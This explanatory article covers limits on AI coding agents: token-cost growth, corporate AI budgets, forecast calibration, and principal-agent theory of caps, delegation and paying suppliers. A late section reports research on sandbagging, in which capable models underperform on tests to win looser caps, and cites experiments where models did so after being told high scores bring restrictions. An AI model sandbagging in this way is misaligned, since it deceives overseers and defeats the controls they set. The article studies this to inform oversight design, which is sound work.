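# Setting resource and endurance limits on AI agents

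## What is a limit on a delegated AI agent, and what is it for?

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a task by repeatedly calling a language model and acting on its output. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, distinguishes agents, in which the model directs its own process and tool use, from workflows, in which a programmer sets the path in advance. A limit on an agent restricts how much a run may cost, what it may access or change, or how long it may continue before someone reviews it. The party that delegates the task and sets the limit is the principal, a term from economics. A principal can be a person, a company, or another AI system that delegates parts of a larger task.

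A chatbot exchange ends after one reply. An agent's run has no such natural length, and this is why somebody has to choose one.

### One run of a coding agent

A company might keep a list of bugs in its software and give it to a coding agent in the evening. The agent works unattended overnight, and engineers look at the results in the morning. One bug on the list is that the invoice page shows the wrong total when a customer has two discounts.

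*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what happens next in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program around the model, usually called the harness, assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to, and the fault report. The model processes the prompt as tokens, the small chunks of text that providers count and bill for, and generates either a closing message or a tool call, which is a request to do something outside the model, such as run a command. If it generates a tool call, the harness carries out the request, appends the output to the prompt and sends everything back to the model.

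To fix the invoice fault, the agent might search the code for "discount", open two files, write a small test that reproduces the wrong total, change a line, run the tests, find that three now fail, and change the line again. The loop ends when the model produces a message with no tool call, whether or not the fault is fixed. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before then.

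Each round tends to cost more than the last, because the harness resends the whole history every time. Suppose the first prompt holds *a* tokens and every round adds *b* more. Round *n* then sends *a* + (*n* − 1)*b* tokens, and a run of *N* rounds sends *Na* + *bN*(*N* − 1)/2 in total. With a first prompt of 10,000 tokens and 2,000 more per round, fifty rounds send about 2.95 million tokens and a hundred rounds send 10.9 million, about 3.7 times as many.

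Providers reduce this cost by caching the work already done on the unchanged beginning of a prompt and charging less to reuse it. Medisetty (2026), in *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale*, puts a cached read at a tenth of the ordinary input price, and creating a cache entry that lasts five minutes at 1.25 times the ordinary price. At those rates, the hundred-round run above costs as much as 1.3 million ordinary input tokens. That is a large saving, but the run still costs a little over three times as much as the fifty-round run. Bolin writes that with caching the work of running the model grows linearly. This is true of the computation, but providers still charge a small amount for every cached token in every round.

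Those small charges add up in real runs. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 500 real software faults from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. For one of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, cached reads were the largest cost in every phase of the work. In a single run that they traced round by round, this cost rose steadily, with spikes on top whenever the agent opened a new file or ran tests, which added new text to the history.

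The history cannot grow forever because every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once. When the history passes a set size, the harness compacts it, replacing it with a shorter version. Later rounds then cost less, but the model no longer has access to whatever the shorter version leaves out.

### What a principal can limit

- **Tokens**, over one call, one run or one month.
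- **Money.** This is close to a token limit but not the same, because output tokens cost several times as much as input tokens, cached ones a fraction, and models differ widely in price.
- **Elapsed time.** An agent that starts helper agents in parallel can spend a great deal in ten minutes, while one that waits for a slow test suite spends almost nothing.
- **Number of steps**, meaning rounds or tool calls. Steps are easy to count and a poor guide to cost. Medisetty reports a database query that used 1.43 million tokens as an ordinary tool call, and 900 when a script ran the same query and returned only a summary.
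- **Permitted actions**: which folders the agent may change, whether it may reach the internet, whether it may put its own repair into the live product.
- **Length of unattended work**, in hours or in number of repairs, before a person checks.

Resource limits cap what the principal spends in tokens, money, time and steps. An endurance limit caps how long the principal relies on the agent's work without checking it. Endurance here means how long an agent can keep going before its reliability falls below what the principal accepts. Restrictions on actions limit the damage that any single step can do.

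Resource limits and endurance limits are easy to confuse because the same number, such as forty rounds, can serve as either. Suppose an agent is repairing a program overnight. Its third repair introduces a rounding error into a function that the whole program shares, and nine later repairs build on it. The night costs $30 out of a budget of $200, so the agent hits no resource limit, but the engineers still have ten repairs to undo. According to IT Brew's *A survival guide for your AI bills*, Ramp, a corporate-card and expense company, bars its staff from using the most advanced models for certain tasks that run overnight in a loop. That makes each unattended round cheaper, but it doesn't show whether the output is still any good by morning.

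Limits also differ in how strictly they are enforced. Software outside the model can stop a run when it reaches a hard cap, while an advisory budget is only a number in the agent's instructions.

### Too loose and too tight

If a limit is too loose, the principal pays for work that was never going to succeed, or gives an agent with a mistaken plan more time to do damage. If it is too tight, it stops a run that would have succeeded, and the principal loses the result and the money already spent on it.

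There is good evidence that agents use a loose limit badly. Bai and colleagues found that the eight models generally used more tokens on the 100 faults none of them could fix than on the 230 they all fixed. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 and about two million for Kimi K2. The researchers think this is probably because models cannot reliably recognise a hopeless task and stop. When the same model tried the same fault four times, it repeatedly viewed and edited the same files more often in the most expensive attempts, which were no more accurate than attempts of middling cost. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may give up sooner.

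Reducing one of these errors increases the other, as an invented example shows. Suppose the company has 100 repairs. Seventy succeed for under $4 each, ten more would succeed at an average of $7, and twenty will never succeed, however much is spent on them. With a cap of $4, the company loses the ten slow successes. Raising the cap to $10 costs another $3 on each of those ten and another $6 on each of the twenty hopeless repairs. That is $150 in all, or $15 for each additional success, which may or may not be a good price depending on what an engineer would cost instead. Of the $150, $120 is spent on runs that fail anyway, because the company cannot tell at $4 which runs are slow and which are hopeless.

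A limit that is too loose is much easier to notice than one that is too tight. A run that spends $10 and fails appears on the invoice, but if the cap stops a run at $4, nothing records whether it would have finished. A principal who adjusts limits by looking only at the bill will tend to set them too tight.

### How spending outran budgets in 2026

Uber is the best-documented case of a limit being too loose across a whole firm. *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months* (Angelo, 2026) reports that the overspending came after an internal leaderboard ranked teams by how much they used AI tools. *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (Mills, 2026) reports that the budget ran out within the first quarter, rather than in four months. Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said it was very hard to connect the extra use with more useful features for customers.

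The consultancy Bain found that the cost of tokens halved from December 2024 to 2025 while consumption grew by 450%, according to Fortune (2026), so rising prices did not cause the increase in spending. If both figures describe the same buyers, spending rose to about 2.75 times its earlier level.

Uber responded by capping spending at $1,500 a month for each employee on each coding tool, its spokesperson told Bloomberg (*Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs*, 2026). Willison (2026) calculates that an engineer with two tools could therefore spend $36,000 a year, and takes this as a hint of what Uber thinks the tools are worth. By August, Medisetty was describing a softer policy in which employees had one shared allowance across their interactive tools, with alerts at 50, 80 and 100% of expected spending, and a manager could approve more. Neither account explains how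 the two policies relate. Mills also writes that Uber "caps" sessions at 400,000 tokens, but in Medisetty's account the harness compacts the history at that point and the session continues.

By Uber's own figures, weekly agent requests grew 9.4 times between February and August, while total spending has been roughly stable since April. This is weak evidence of what caps do, because over the same months Uber also moved work to cheaper models, changed its caching and shortened the text sent with each request.

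Other employers have set different limits. Gurman's *Apple lowers internal AI usage budgets in move to reduce spending* reports that Apple cut the daily cap for some engineers from $300 to $200 in October 2026. Some employees told him that few people had been using the full $300. If so, the old cap restrained hardly anyone. Tesla set a cap of $200 a week. Among the advertising agencies in Digiday's *The case for and against AI token capping*, PMG stops staff at $50 a day and gives those who hit the limit repeatedly either a larger budget or advice on cheaper models. Brainlabs prefers what its chief executive calls "checkpoints," in which someone who uses up an allowance shows the work to a department head, who grants more if the work is good. Most firms spend far too little to need such measures. Ramp's data, reported by Mint, put the median client at $11 per employee per month and the top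 1% at about $7,450.

Most of these caps apply to a person over a day, a week or a month. They protect the firm's accounts, but they are too coarse for the company with the overnight repairs. One hopeless run can use up most of a monthly allowance, and late in the month the cap may stop a run that was two rounds from finishing. The company needs a limit for each repair, which requires a forecast for each one.

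### What makes a forecast good

One way for the company to get forecasts is to ask the agent, before it starts a task, for the probability that it will succeed. Its forecasts are calibrated if they match the outcomes, so that tasks with a forecast of 70% succeed 70% of the time. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to the tasks that succeed than to the ones that fail. A common measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Overconfidence is the average forecast minus the actual success rate.

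Here are invented forecasts from three agents for ten repairs. For simplicity, all three agents succeed on the same six repairs and fail on the other four.

| | Result | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs 1–4 | succeeded | 60% | 95% | 80% |
| Repairs 5–6 | succeeded | 60% | 95% | 40% |
| Repair 7 | failed | 60% | 85% | 80% |
| Repairs 8–10 | failed | 60% | 85% | 40% |
| Average forecast | 60% succeeded | 60% | 91% | 60% |
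| Overconfidence | | 0 | 31 points | 0 |
| AUROC | | 0.5 | 1 | 0.71 |

Agent A is perfectly calibrated, so the company can plan on six successes, but its forecasts don't help the company choose between repairs. Agent B is wildly overconfident, since none of the repairs it put at 85% succeeded, but it ranks the repairs perfectly. A company that had learned this from past runs could fund only the repairs Agent B put at 90% or higher and waste no money. Agent C is also calibrated (four of the five repairs it put at 80% succeeded, and two of the five it put at 40%), and it ranks the repairs moderately well.

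An agent can have zero overconfidence and still be poorly calibrated. If it had given 40% to all six successes and 90% to all four failures, its forecasts would also average 60%, even though every one was on the wrong side of 50%. Ten tasks are also far too few to judge a real agent. If each repair independently had a 60% chance of success, exactly six of the ten would succeed only about a quarter of the time.

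Forecasting how many tokens a repair will use raises the same problem, because the company has few alternatives to asking the agent. The engineer who wrote "wrong total with two discounts" may not know whether the cause is in one line or spread across three modules. Bai and colleagues found that experts' ratings of difficulty only weakly predicted how many tokens agents used. They point out that the agent has privileged access to what drives its usage: the files it would explore, the tools it would call, and how much planning it would do. Yet when they had each of eight models inspect the code and estimate its own usage before starting, all eight tended to estimate too low. So the agent is best placed to estimate what a repair needs, but it is also what the limit is there to restrain, and its estimates are not reliable enough to adopt without adjustment.

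## Why restrict an agent that knows more about the task than you do?

A limit on a better-informed agent will sometimes stop it from doing the right thing, so the limit is worth imposing only if the agent would otherwise use its freedom badly. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (2025), an annotated reading list, traces economists' basic framework for studying this trade-off to a 1978 dissertation by Bengt Holmström. In the economics literature, an agent is anyone who acts for a principal, such as a manager who invests a firm's money.

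*Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey, describes a principal who cannot use payments to steer an agent and controls only the set of decisions open to it. The agent observes the facts and picks the decision it likes best from that set. The principal foresees this and chooses the set that gives the best result on average. "Anything up to $4" is one example of a set. A fixed allowance is a set with a single member, and full discretion is the set of all possible decisions.

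An arrangement without payments suits a company that uses a coding agent, because the company can't offer a language model a bonus. A developer can reward behaviour during training, but a customer mostly decides what the agent is allowed to do.

### Deriving the cap

In the standard example, θ (theta) is the amount a task really needs, on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The agent observes θ and the principal doesn't. The principal wants to spend exactly θ, and its loss is the square of the error, so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The agent prefers to spend θ + *b*, where *b* is its bias, the gap between the amount the agent prefers and the amount the principal would want with the same information.

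Suppose the company's jobs need anywhere from 0 to 100 hours of the agent's time, and with no cap the agent always works 20 hours too long, perhaps because it keeps tidying code that already works. Then *b* is 0.2, and the loss on every uncapped job is 400 (in squared hours). If the company ignores what the agent knows and gives every job 50 hours, the expected loss is the variance of the need, 10,000/12, or 833. So the company does better by letting the biased agent decide how long to work than by giving every job the same number of hours.

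Now add a cap, *c*. As long as θ is below *c* − *b*, the agent gets what it wants and the loss is *b*². Above that point the agent takes exactly *c*, and the loss is (*c* − θ)². Averaging over all values of θ gives

*L*(*c*) = *b*²(*c* − *b*) + [*b*³ + (1 − *c*)³]/3.

The derivative is *b*² − (1 − *c*)², which is zero at *c* = 1 − *b*, so the company should set a cap of 80 hours. The expected loss at the best cap is *b*² − 4*b*³/3, which comes to 293.

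The 80-hour cap is right because it matches what the company would choose itself if it knew only that the agent had reached the cap. The agent reaches it whenever a job needs 60 hours or more, so the company can infer only that the job needs between 60 and 100 hours, and those needs average 80. A 90-hour cap would be too high because the agent would reach it on jobs needing 70 hours or more, which need 85 on average.

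| Hours the job needs | Hours taken under the cap | Error with the cap | Error without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50 | 20 too many | 20 too many |
| 60 | 80 | 20 too many | 20 too many |
| 70 | 80 | 10 too many | 20 too many |
| 80 | 80 | none | 20 too many |
| 90 | 80 | 10 too few | 20 too many |
| 100 | 80 | 20 too few | 20 too many |

The cap doesn't reduce waste on jobs that need less than 60 hours, which are most of them. Jobs that need more than 80 hours get less time than they need, but in the model they turn out no worse than they would without a cap, because ten missing hours do as much harm as ten wasted ones.

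That favors caps too much, since a repair that stops ten hours early may be worth nothing. Suppose the company weighs squared shortfalls *k* times as heavily as squared excesses. The derivative becomes *b*² − *k*(1 − *c*)², and the best cap rises to 1 − *b*/√*k*. This is 90 hours when *k* = 4 and 96 hours when *k* = 25.

### Asking the agent and then deciding

Instead of setting a cap, the company could ask the agent how many hours a job needs and then decide for itself, but it has no way to verify the answer. If the company believed every report, the agent would report 20 hours more than the job needs, and if the company subtracted 20 hours to correct for this, the agent would add 40. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that in equilibrium the informed side, here the agent, reveals only which of several intervals the truth lies in.

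In the lecture notes *Cheap Talk*, Wolitzky (2024) gives the rule for the boundaries between intervals when all needs are equally likely: each boundary equals twice the previous one, minus the one before that, plus 4*b*. With a bias of 20 hours, only two intervals fit, and they meet at 10 hours. The agent can credibly report "under 10" or "over 10", and the company grants the midpoint of the reported interval, 5 or 55 hours. An agent with a 10-hour job wants 30 hours, which is equally far from 5 and 55. It prefers 5 for smaller jobs and 55 for larger ones, so it has no reason to lie. But the company gives 55 hours to every job that needs between 10 and 100, and its expected loss is about 608, which is more than it would lose by letting the agent take whatever it liked.

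The cap does better because the company commits itself in advance. Suppose the agent takes 50 hours under the cap of 80. The company can then work out that the job needs 30 and would like to take back the other 20. If it does, the agent has a reason to ask for more next time, and the company will get inflated reports again. Wolitzky notes that delegation can achieve more than advice because the principal's response doesn't have to be the one it would prefer after the fact. *Relational delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2007) studies a principal who can commit only partly, and derives that commitment from an indefinitely repeated relationship. The commitment that matters here is to leave alone whatever the agent chooses below the cap, whereas a hard cap in software makes it difficult to raise the limit during a run.

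The economist Wouter Dessein compared delegating to an agent with asking it for information in 2002. As *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) summarises his result, delegation is efficient only when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's that the principal can safely rely on the agent's information. In the company's case, full discretion is better than asking until the bias reaches about 29 hours. Beyond that, the agent's reports carry no information, and a fixed 50 hours is better than full discretion.

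The agent may also have reasons to avoid being questioned. *Communication in Settings with No Transfers* (Melumad and Shibano, 1991) shows that when the two sides disagree enough, communication helps the decision maker and leaves the informed party worse off.

A company that keeps the final say may still not be the one deciding. If an engineer approves every request for a larger budget because only the agent has read the code, the engineer has formal authority and the agent has real authority. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole drew this distinction in 1997. *Behavioural feasible set* summarises their work as showing that real authority goes to whoever controls information and initiative. The paper adds that an AI system can steer an organisation's choice by selecting which options to present and how to frame the trade-offs. An approval step restrains the agent only if the approver has independent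 information, such as test results or the cost of similar repairs, whereas a cap requires no such knowledge of the individual job.

### How much discretion, and in what form

The same formulas give the best cap for other levels of bias. All losses are in squared hours.

| Bias in hours | Best cap | Loss with the cap | Loss with full discretion | Loss when the company asks, then decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
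| 5 | 95 | 23 | 25 | 159 |
| 10 | 90 | 87 | 100 | 308 |
| 20 | 80 | 293 | 400 | 608 |
| 30 | 70 | 540 | 900 | 833 |
| 40 | 60 | 747 | 1,600 | 833 |
| 50 | 50 | 833 | 2,500 | 833 |

An agent with a smaller bias should have more discretion, a general result that *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* credits to Holmström. In the table, a cap helps little when the agent is nearly aligned. With a bias of 5 hours, the cap only reduces the loss from 25 to 23. With a bias of 50 hours, the agent hits the cap on every job, so the cap acts as a fixed allowance.

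Economists have worked out when a simple limit, such as a cap, does at least as well as anything more complicated. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, show that a single interval of permitted decisions is best when the two sides' preferences are sufficiently aligned. Their earlier paper found that for small biases, a simple cap is optimal for any smooth distribution of needs. According to He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation without Priors*, earlier work shows that with squared losses and a constant bias, an interval is optimal under a regularity condition on the distribution, even if the principal may randomise.

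Intervals can fail when the bias varies from job to job. Melumad and Shibano found that with enough disagreement the best rule is discontinuous, so the decision jumps as the need rises. For example, an agent that barely distinguishes small jobs from large ones might want 37.5 hours for the smallest job, 62.5 for the largest, and proportionate amounts in between. Under full discretion the company's loss is 469, and no cap or floor reduces it. But if the company permits only 25 hours or 75, the agent can't choose a middle amount and has to act on what it knows about the job. It picks 25 for every job that needs less than 50 and 75 for every job that needs more, and the loss falls to 208.

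These results assume that the principal knows how often large and small jobs come up. He and colleagues drop that assumption and minimise the worst-case loss instead. They find that, among fixed rules, full delegation over the range of possible needs is optimal if the bias is at most half the range, and a single fixed decision is optimal if the bias is larger. In the company's case, the worst-case loss is 400 under both full delegation and the 80-hour cap, so a company that has no idea how often large jobs come up does not increase its worst-case loss by setting the cap.

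They also find that a randomised rule does better than any fixed one. The agent may always choose a low default but never anything in a band just above it. A lottery determines whether it may also choose from a higher range. For a bias of 20 hours, this reduces the worst-case loss only from 400 to 393, which hardly justifies the complication. For a bias of 50 hours, it reduces the loss from 2,500 to about 1,665.

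### Several resources at once

A company usually limits more than one thing. *Delegating Resource Allocation* (Galperti, 2015) studies an agent that divides a fixed total among several uses and undervalues one of them. Its main example is a government that spends too much on public services and leaves too little for private consumption, although it agrees with society about how to divide the spending among the services. A coding agent might similarly agree with the company about how to divide tokens among reading code, planning and editing, but use too few for tests.

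The obvious remedy is to set a minimum number of tokens for testing, which also caps the total for everything else. Galperti shows that a minimum works better than full discretion if it forces the agent to test more in some cases. More surprisingly, a cap on reading alone also works better, even though the company and the agent agree about reading. Some of the tokens the cap frees go into tests, which the company values more than the agent does. The cap also distorts the division between reading, planning and editing, but small departures from a division that both sides favour do little harm.

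Surprisingly, adding such specific caps to an overall cap helps when the agent's bias is weak, not when it is strong. If the bias is weak, the overall cap should be high, but a high cap allows runs in which a single activity consumes far too much. Specific caps prevent this. If the bias is strong, the overall cap should be tight enough to bind all the time, and specific caps only add distortion. A long list of detailed limits can therefore be a sign of a fairly well-aligned agent. Galperti considers only caps and floors, partly because the general problem with several resources is so hard to solve. A floor under testing guarantees only that the agent spends tokens on tests, since the company may not see how much effort went into them.

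Many jobs can also share one budget. Galperti describes a 2014 paper by Alexander Frankel in which an agent has the same bias on every decision, the principal doesn't know its size or direction, and the principal fixes only the average decision. Suppose the company gives the agent 100 jobs and requires an average of exactly 50 hours each. The agent would like 20 extra hours on every job, but the fixed average prevents this, so it divides the hours according to need and the constant bias cancels out. The only remaining error arises because this batch of jobs may need more or less time than usual. The expected loss per job is about 8, compared with 293 under separate caps. Even with three jobs, it would be 278.

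This works only if the agent knows all the needs before it divides the hours. The agent doing the overnight repairs handles them one at a time and cannot reliably tell which are hopeless, so it could spend most of a shared budget on a single fault. The company therefore has reason to keep a cap on each repair as well.

### Applying the theory to AI agents

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) is the most direct application so far. It uses the same squared-loss model, derives the same cap of 1 − *b*, and suggests that the cap can represent a limit on spending, tool use or authorisation. It interprets an AI system's "preferences" either literally, as a product of training, or as shorthand for consistent behaviour. Under the second interpretation, an agent that regularly takes 20 hours too many has a bias of 20 hours, and nobody has to settle what a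 language model wants.

A harder problem is that the company doesn't know *b*, the agent's bias. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) objects that the classic models assume the principal knows this bias, which is unrealistic for AI. Bergemann and colleagues allow for uncertainty about the bias. If a single cap applies to every agent the company might have, and all of them are capable of reaching it, the best cap is 1 − √E[*b*²], where E[*b*²] is the average of the squared bias. If the bias is equally likely to be 10 hours or 30, the cap should be 77.6 hours, slightly tighter than the 80 for a bias known to be 20. The average squared bias equals the squared average plus the variance, so a company can loosen the cap when training makes agents less biased or when research narrows the uncertainty about their bias.

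The company might also test each agent and give higher caps to the more capable ones. Bergemann and colleagues assume that a weak agent cannot fake ability, while a strong one can hide it. If more capable agents are less biased, the ideal cap rises with the test score, so no agent gains by doing badly, and the company does as well as if it had known each agent's capability and bias. If more capable agents are more biased, the ideal cap may fall as the score rises. A strong agent could then get a looser cap by deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. In that case the company can do no better than set one cap for all agents, so the test doesn't help. The researchers cite experiments in which models did underperform after being told that a high score would lead to restrictions. Their own paper is purely theoretical, with examples they describe as deliberately stylised,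 and it doesn't measure any real agent's bias.

Limits can also affect what people tell an agent. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026) proves that when an AI system acts on a person's report, no guardrail can change the outcome of an honest report while also keeping the best action available and giving the person no incentive to misreport. Suppose the company caps ordinary repairs at $4 and urgent ones at $10. An engineer who needs $7 for an ordinary repair can get it by marking the repair urgent. The company can prevent this by capping all repairs at $4, but then nobody can get the $7 repair.

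If the agent acts on estimates that are too low, the same algebra gives a floor instead of a cap. An agent that sets its own allowance 20 hours below what each job needs should never get less than 20 hours. This floor raises the allowance on jobs that need less than 40 hours, which need 20 on average, and the expected loss is again 293. One agent may need both a floor and a cap. The models that Bai and colleagues tested underestimated their usage before starting, but also used a lot of resources on faults they could not fix.

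But an agent that estimates too low is probably mistaken rather than biased, and the model does not include this distinction. A mistaken agent does not adjust its reports to get its way, so if its estimates are always 20 hours too low, the company can add 20 hours to each one. That removes the loss entirely, which is far better than a floor. This fails with a biased agent that knows about the correction, because the agent changes its reports to offset it. So before correcting an agent's estimates, a company needs some idea of whether the agent would change them in response.

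Errors that vary from job to job are harder to correct, and the standard model leaves them out because it assumes that the agent observes the need perfectly. Suppose the agent's estimates are right on average but typically miss by 20 hours in either direction, regardless of the size of the job. Following them produces a loss of 400, the same as a constant bias of 20 hours with no cap. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of hours no longer helps, but the company can reduce the loss to about 270 by moving each estimate about a third of the way towards 50, the average need. If the typical error exceeds 29 hours, giving every job 50 hours is better than following the unadjusted estimates, even though the agent is honest and has read the code.

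## What if the principal cannot see the agent's effort or progress?

So far the company could see how many hours the agent took, and the only thing it didn't know was how many the job needed. A company that buys repairs from an outside supplier may see much less. The supplier pays to run the agent and delivers a repair, and the company never learns how many tokens were used or which model wrote it. Economists call this moral hazard, meaning that one party can profit at the other's expense by taking actions the other can't observe.

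In the theory, the supplier is the agent because it makes the hidden choices. A supplier that pays for its own tokens is more likely to spend too little than too much, so a cap does not help. The standard remedy is to pay the supplier for the result.

### Paying for results

Suppose a repair is worth 2√*x* dollars to the company when the supplier uses *x* tokens on it, so doubling the value takes four times the tokens. Each token costs the supplier *c* dollars. If the supplier receives a share α of the value, it maximises 2α√*x* − *cx*, so it uses (α/*c*)² tokens. The repair is then worth 2α/*c*, and the company keeps 2α(1 − α)/*c*, which is largest when α is one half. A single firm that bore all the costs and received all the value would use the efficient amount, 1/*c*² tokens. With a half share, the supplier uses a quarter of that.

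In the table, *x* counts batches of 100,000 tokens, and each batch costs the supplier 10 cents.

| Supplier's share | Tokens spent | Value of the repair | Company keeps | Supplier's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.6 million | $5 | $3.75 | $0.63 |
| 50% | 2.5 million | $10 | $5.00 | $2.50 |
| 75% | 5.6 million | $15 | $3.75 | $5.63 |
| 100% | 10 million | $20 | $0 | $10.00 |

The company knowingly settles for a repair worth $10, because giving the agent a large enough share to get a better one would cost the company more than the improvement is worth. If it could see how many tokens the agent used, it would require 10 million, pay the $10 they cost, and keep the other $10 of the repair's value.

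The company can get the efficient repair without seeing the supplier's effort or progress if the supplier pays it a fee in advance, up to $10 here, and then keeps the whole value of the repair. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) points out that this works only if the supplier is indifferent to risk and can afford the fee.

### Hiding the choice of model

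A supplier can also save money by using a cheaper model. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, Sreenivas and Larson (2026) study a supplier that secretly chooses both the model and the number of tokens, *x*. They assume that accuracy on a task follows *M*(1 − e^(−*kx*)), where *M* is the highest accuracy a model can reach and *k* is how quickly accuracy approaches *M* as *x* increases. The more capable model has a higher *M* and costs more per token. The company can check only the accuracy, which it does for free, and pays the supplier a share α of the value of that accuracy.

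Each model has a minimum share, τ = *c*/(*Mk*), below which the supplier spends no tokens, where *c* is the cost of a token divided by the value of one percentage point of accuracy. At a share α above the minimum, the supplier spends ln(α/τ)/*k* tokens. If only one model existed, the company's best share would be √τ. With two models, the supplier typically uses the cheap one when its share is below a threshold and the better one when its share is above it. The company works out its best contract on each side of the threshold and picks the more profitable. In some cases the better model is more profitable for the supplier at every share, so there is no threshold.

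Sreenivas and Larson fitted these curves to six small open-weight models from the Llama, DeepSeek and Gemma families, using mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions from many disciplines. They added a minimum number of tokens that a model must use before it gets anything right, and the curves fit closely. They then let a learning algorithm play the supplier, and its switching points were usually within 10 to 15% of the predicted ones. For two Llama models on the mathematics problems, the predicted switch was at a share of 37%, and the algorithm switched at 41%.

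The fitted values for that pair imply that a company raising the supplier's share in small steps would see its returns fall before they rise, and might give up too early. At a share of 14%, the best share for the small model, the supplier gets about 43% of the problems right, and the company keeps the value of 37 percentage points. At just under 37%, the supplier still uses the small model and the company keeps only 30 points. Just above that threshold, the supplier switches to the better model, accuracy jumps to 70%, and the company keeps about 45 points. The supplier's token use falls from roughly 695 to 590 per problem, so the gain comes from the better model.

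These figures depend on costs the researchers chose. They fixed the cheap model's price and, for most pairs, set the other model's price so that a switch would occur. The experiment therefore shows that a learning algorithm can find the predicted switch, but not whether suppliers facing real prices would make it.

*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) cites research that found it hard to detect from responses alone when a supplier has substituted a cheaper model. The paper proposes combining payment for performance with selective inspection. Inspection also protects honest suppliers, since evaluations are noisy and a supplier that paid for the best model may still get a poor score.

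### When the supplier charges by the token

Most companies pay for tokens rather than finished repairs, and this reverses the problem. Suppose the supplier in the first example charges 12.5 cents for each batch of tokens that costs it 10. The company would like it to spend 6.4 million tokens, which produces a repair worth $16 for $8. But the supplier earns 2.5 cents on every further batch, however little the batch improves the repair. At 25.6 million tokens, the repair is worth $32 and the bill is also $32, so the company gains nothing, while the supplier's profit rises from $1.60 to $6.40.

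The company needs a cap at 6.4 million tokens or a way to check that the tokens were used for useful work. A stronger reward would not fix the excess token use, because the reward causes it.

Competition doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Velasco, Rontogiannis et al., 2026) gives an example with two providers that each charge 25% more than their costs. The customer values each percentage point of accuracy at 2 cents. The first provider can answer with 70% accuracy at a cost of 25 cents, or reason for longer and reach 90% at a cost of $1. After paying, the customer gains $1.09 from the short answer and 55 cents from the long one. The second provider is so much worse that the customer stays with the first either way. The first provider therefore gives the long answer, which earns it 25 cents instead of 6. In the paper's experiments with open models, such behaviour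 made the market up to 19% inefficient.

They propose an auction in which providers bid a price and an expected quality. The auction leads to the efficient amount of computation and guarantees the customer at least the value of the second-best offer. In the example, that guarantee is worth 50 cents, slightly less than the customer gets now, so the provider could capture the entire improvement. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026) tested a related auction and found that the winning provider's margin ranged from 10% to 71%, depending on the task and the quality required.

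A dishonest provider can overcharge more easily by misreporting the number of tokens than by generating extra reasoning. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) explains that the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. If a model generates "Damascus" as two tokens, the provider could report four, and the customer, who sees the same word either way, couldn't tell. The paper proves that only prices proportional to the number of characters remove the incentive to misreport. Charging by the character would still reward long answers, though.

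Hidden reasoning leaves even more room for abuse. Many providers charge for the tokens a model generates while reasoning but don't show them to the customer. *CoIn* (2025) reports that these hidden tokens often outnumber the tokens in the answer by more than ten to one. With agents, a provider could also pad the number of calls, which *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) terms "call inflation".

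Researchers have proposed several kinds of audit, which differ mainly in what they require from the provider:

- *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a statistical test for false token counts. A trusted third party runs it and needs access to the model's token probabilities.
- *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) estimates from the prompt and the answer alone how much hidden reasoning a request should have needed. The customer can do this without the provider's help.
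- Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, look for providers that secretly make visible answers longer. The auditor sends each question twice, once with an added instruction that encourages a longer answer. An honest service's answers grow a lot, while answers that the provider has already inflated grow much less.

In tests on four open models, the audit by Chen and colleagues detected 85.1% of the inflation on average, with false alarms in fewer than 2% of cases. It flagged 7 of 15 commercial services. If the false-alarm rate were the same outside the laboratory, 15 honest services would produce less than one flag on average, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But a flag doesn't prove fraud, because the researchers count any undisclosed intervention that lengthens answers as inflation, even one the provider claims is meant to improve them.

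A cap limits the loss from all of these practices without detecting them, but it doesn't restore the lost work. If a third of the tokens are padding, a run that stops at 6.4 million tokens has done only about 4.3 million tokens' worth of work, and the company may wrongly conclude that the repair was too hard.

Paying by result would remove the provider's incentive to pad the agent's output. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) argues for such contracts because payment per token encourages wordiness, while a flat subscription encourages the provider to save money by lowering quality. It acknowledges that somebody must then evaluate the results, which is costly, noisy and often also done by AI. Under such contracts, the provider also takes on the risk of an expensive run. Bai and colleagues expect charging by consumption to remain the most practical option until providers can estimate costs better in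 advance.

### Hidden progress

To repair a fault, an agent often has to find the cause and then write a fix. The company can test the fix, but when the agent reports that it has found the cause, the company may have to take its word for it.

Green and Taylor (2016) analyse a project of this kind in *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress*. The principal pays a running cost of *c* per hour. Each hour, the agent either works or diverts the money to its own use. While the agent works, a breakthrough arrives at random at rate λ. Diverting the money produces no progress but gives the agent a private benefit of φ. The finished project is worth Π to the principal. The agent has no money, so the principal can reward it but can't fine it. Both sides know the project is worth finishing, so a principal who could see the agent working would never stop it.

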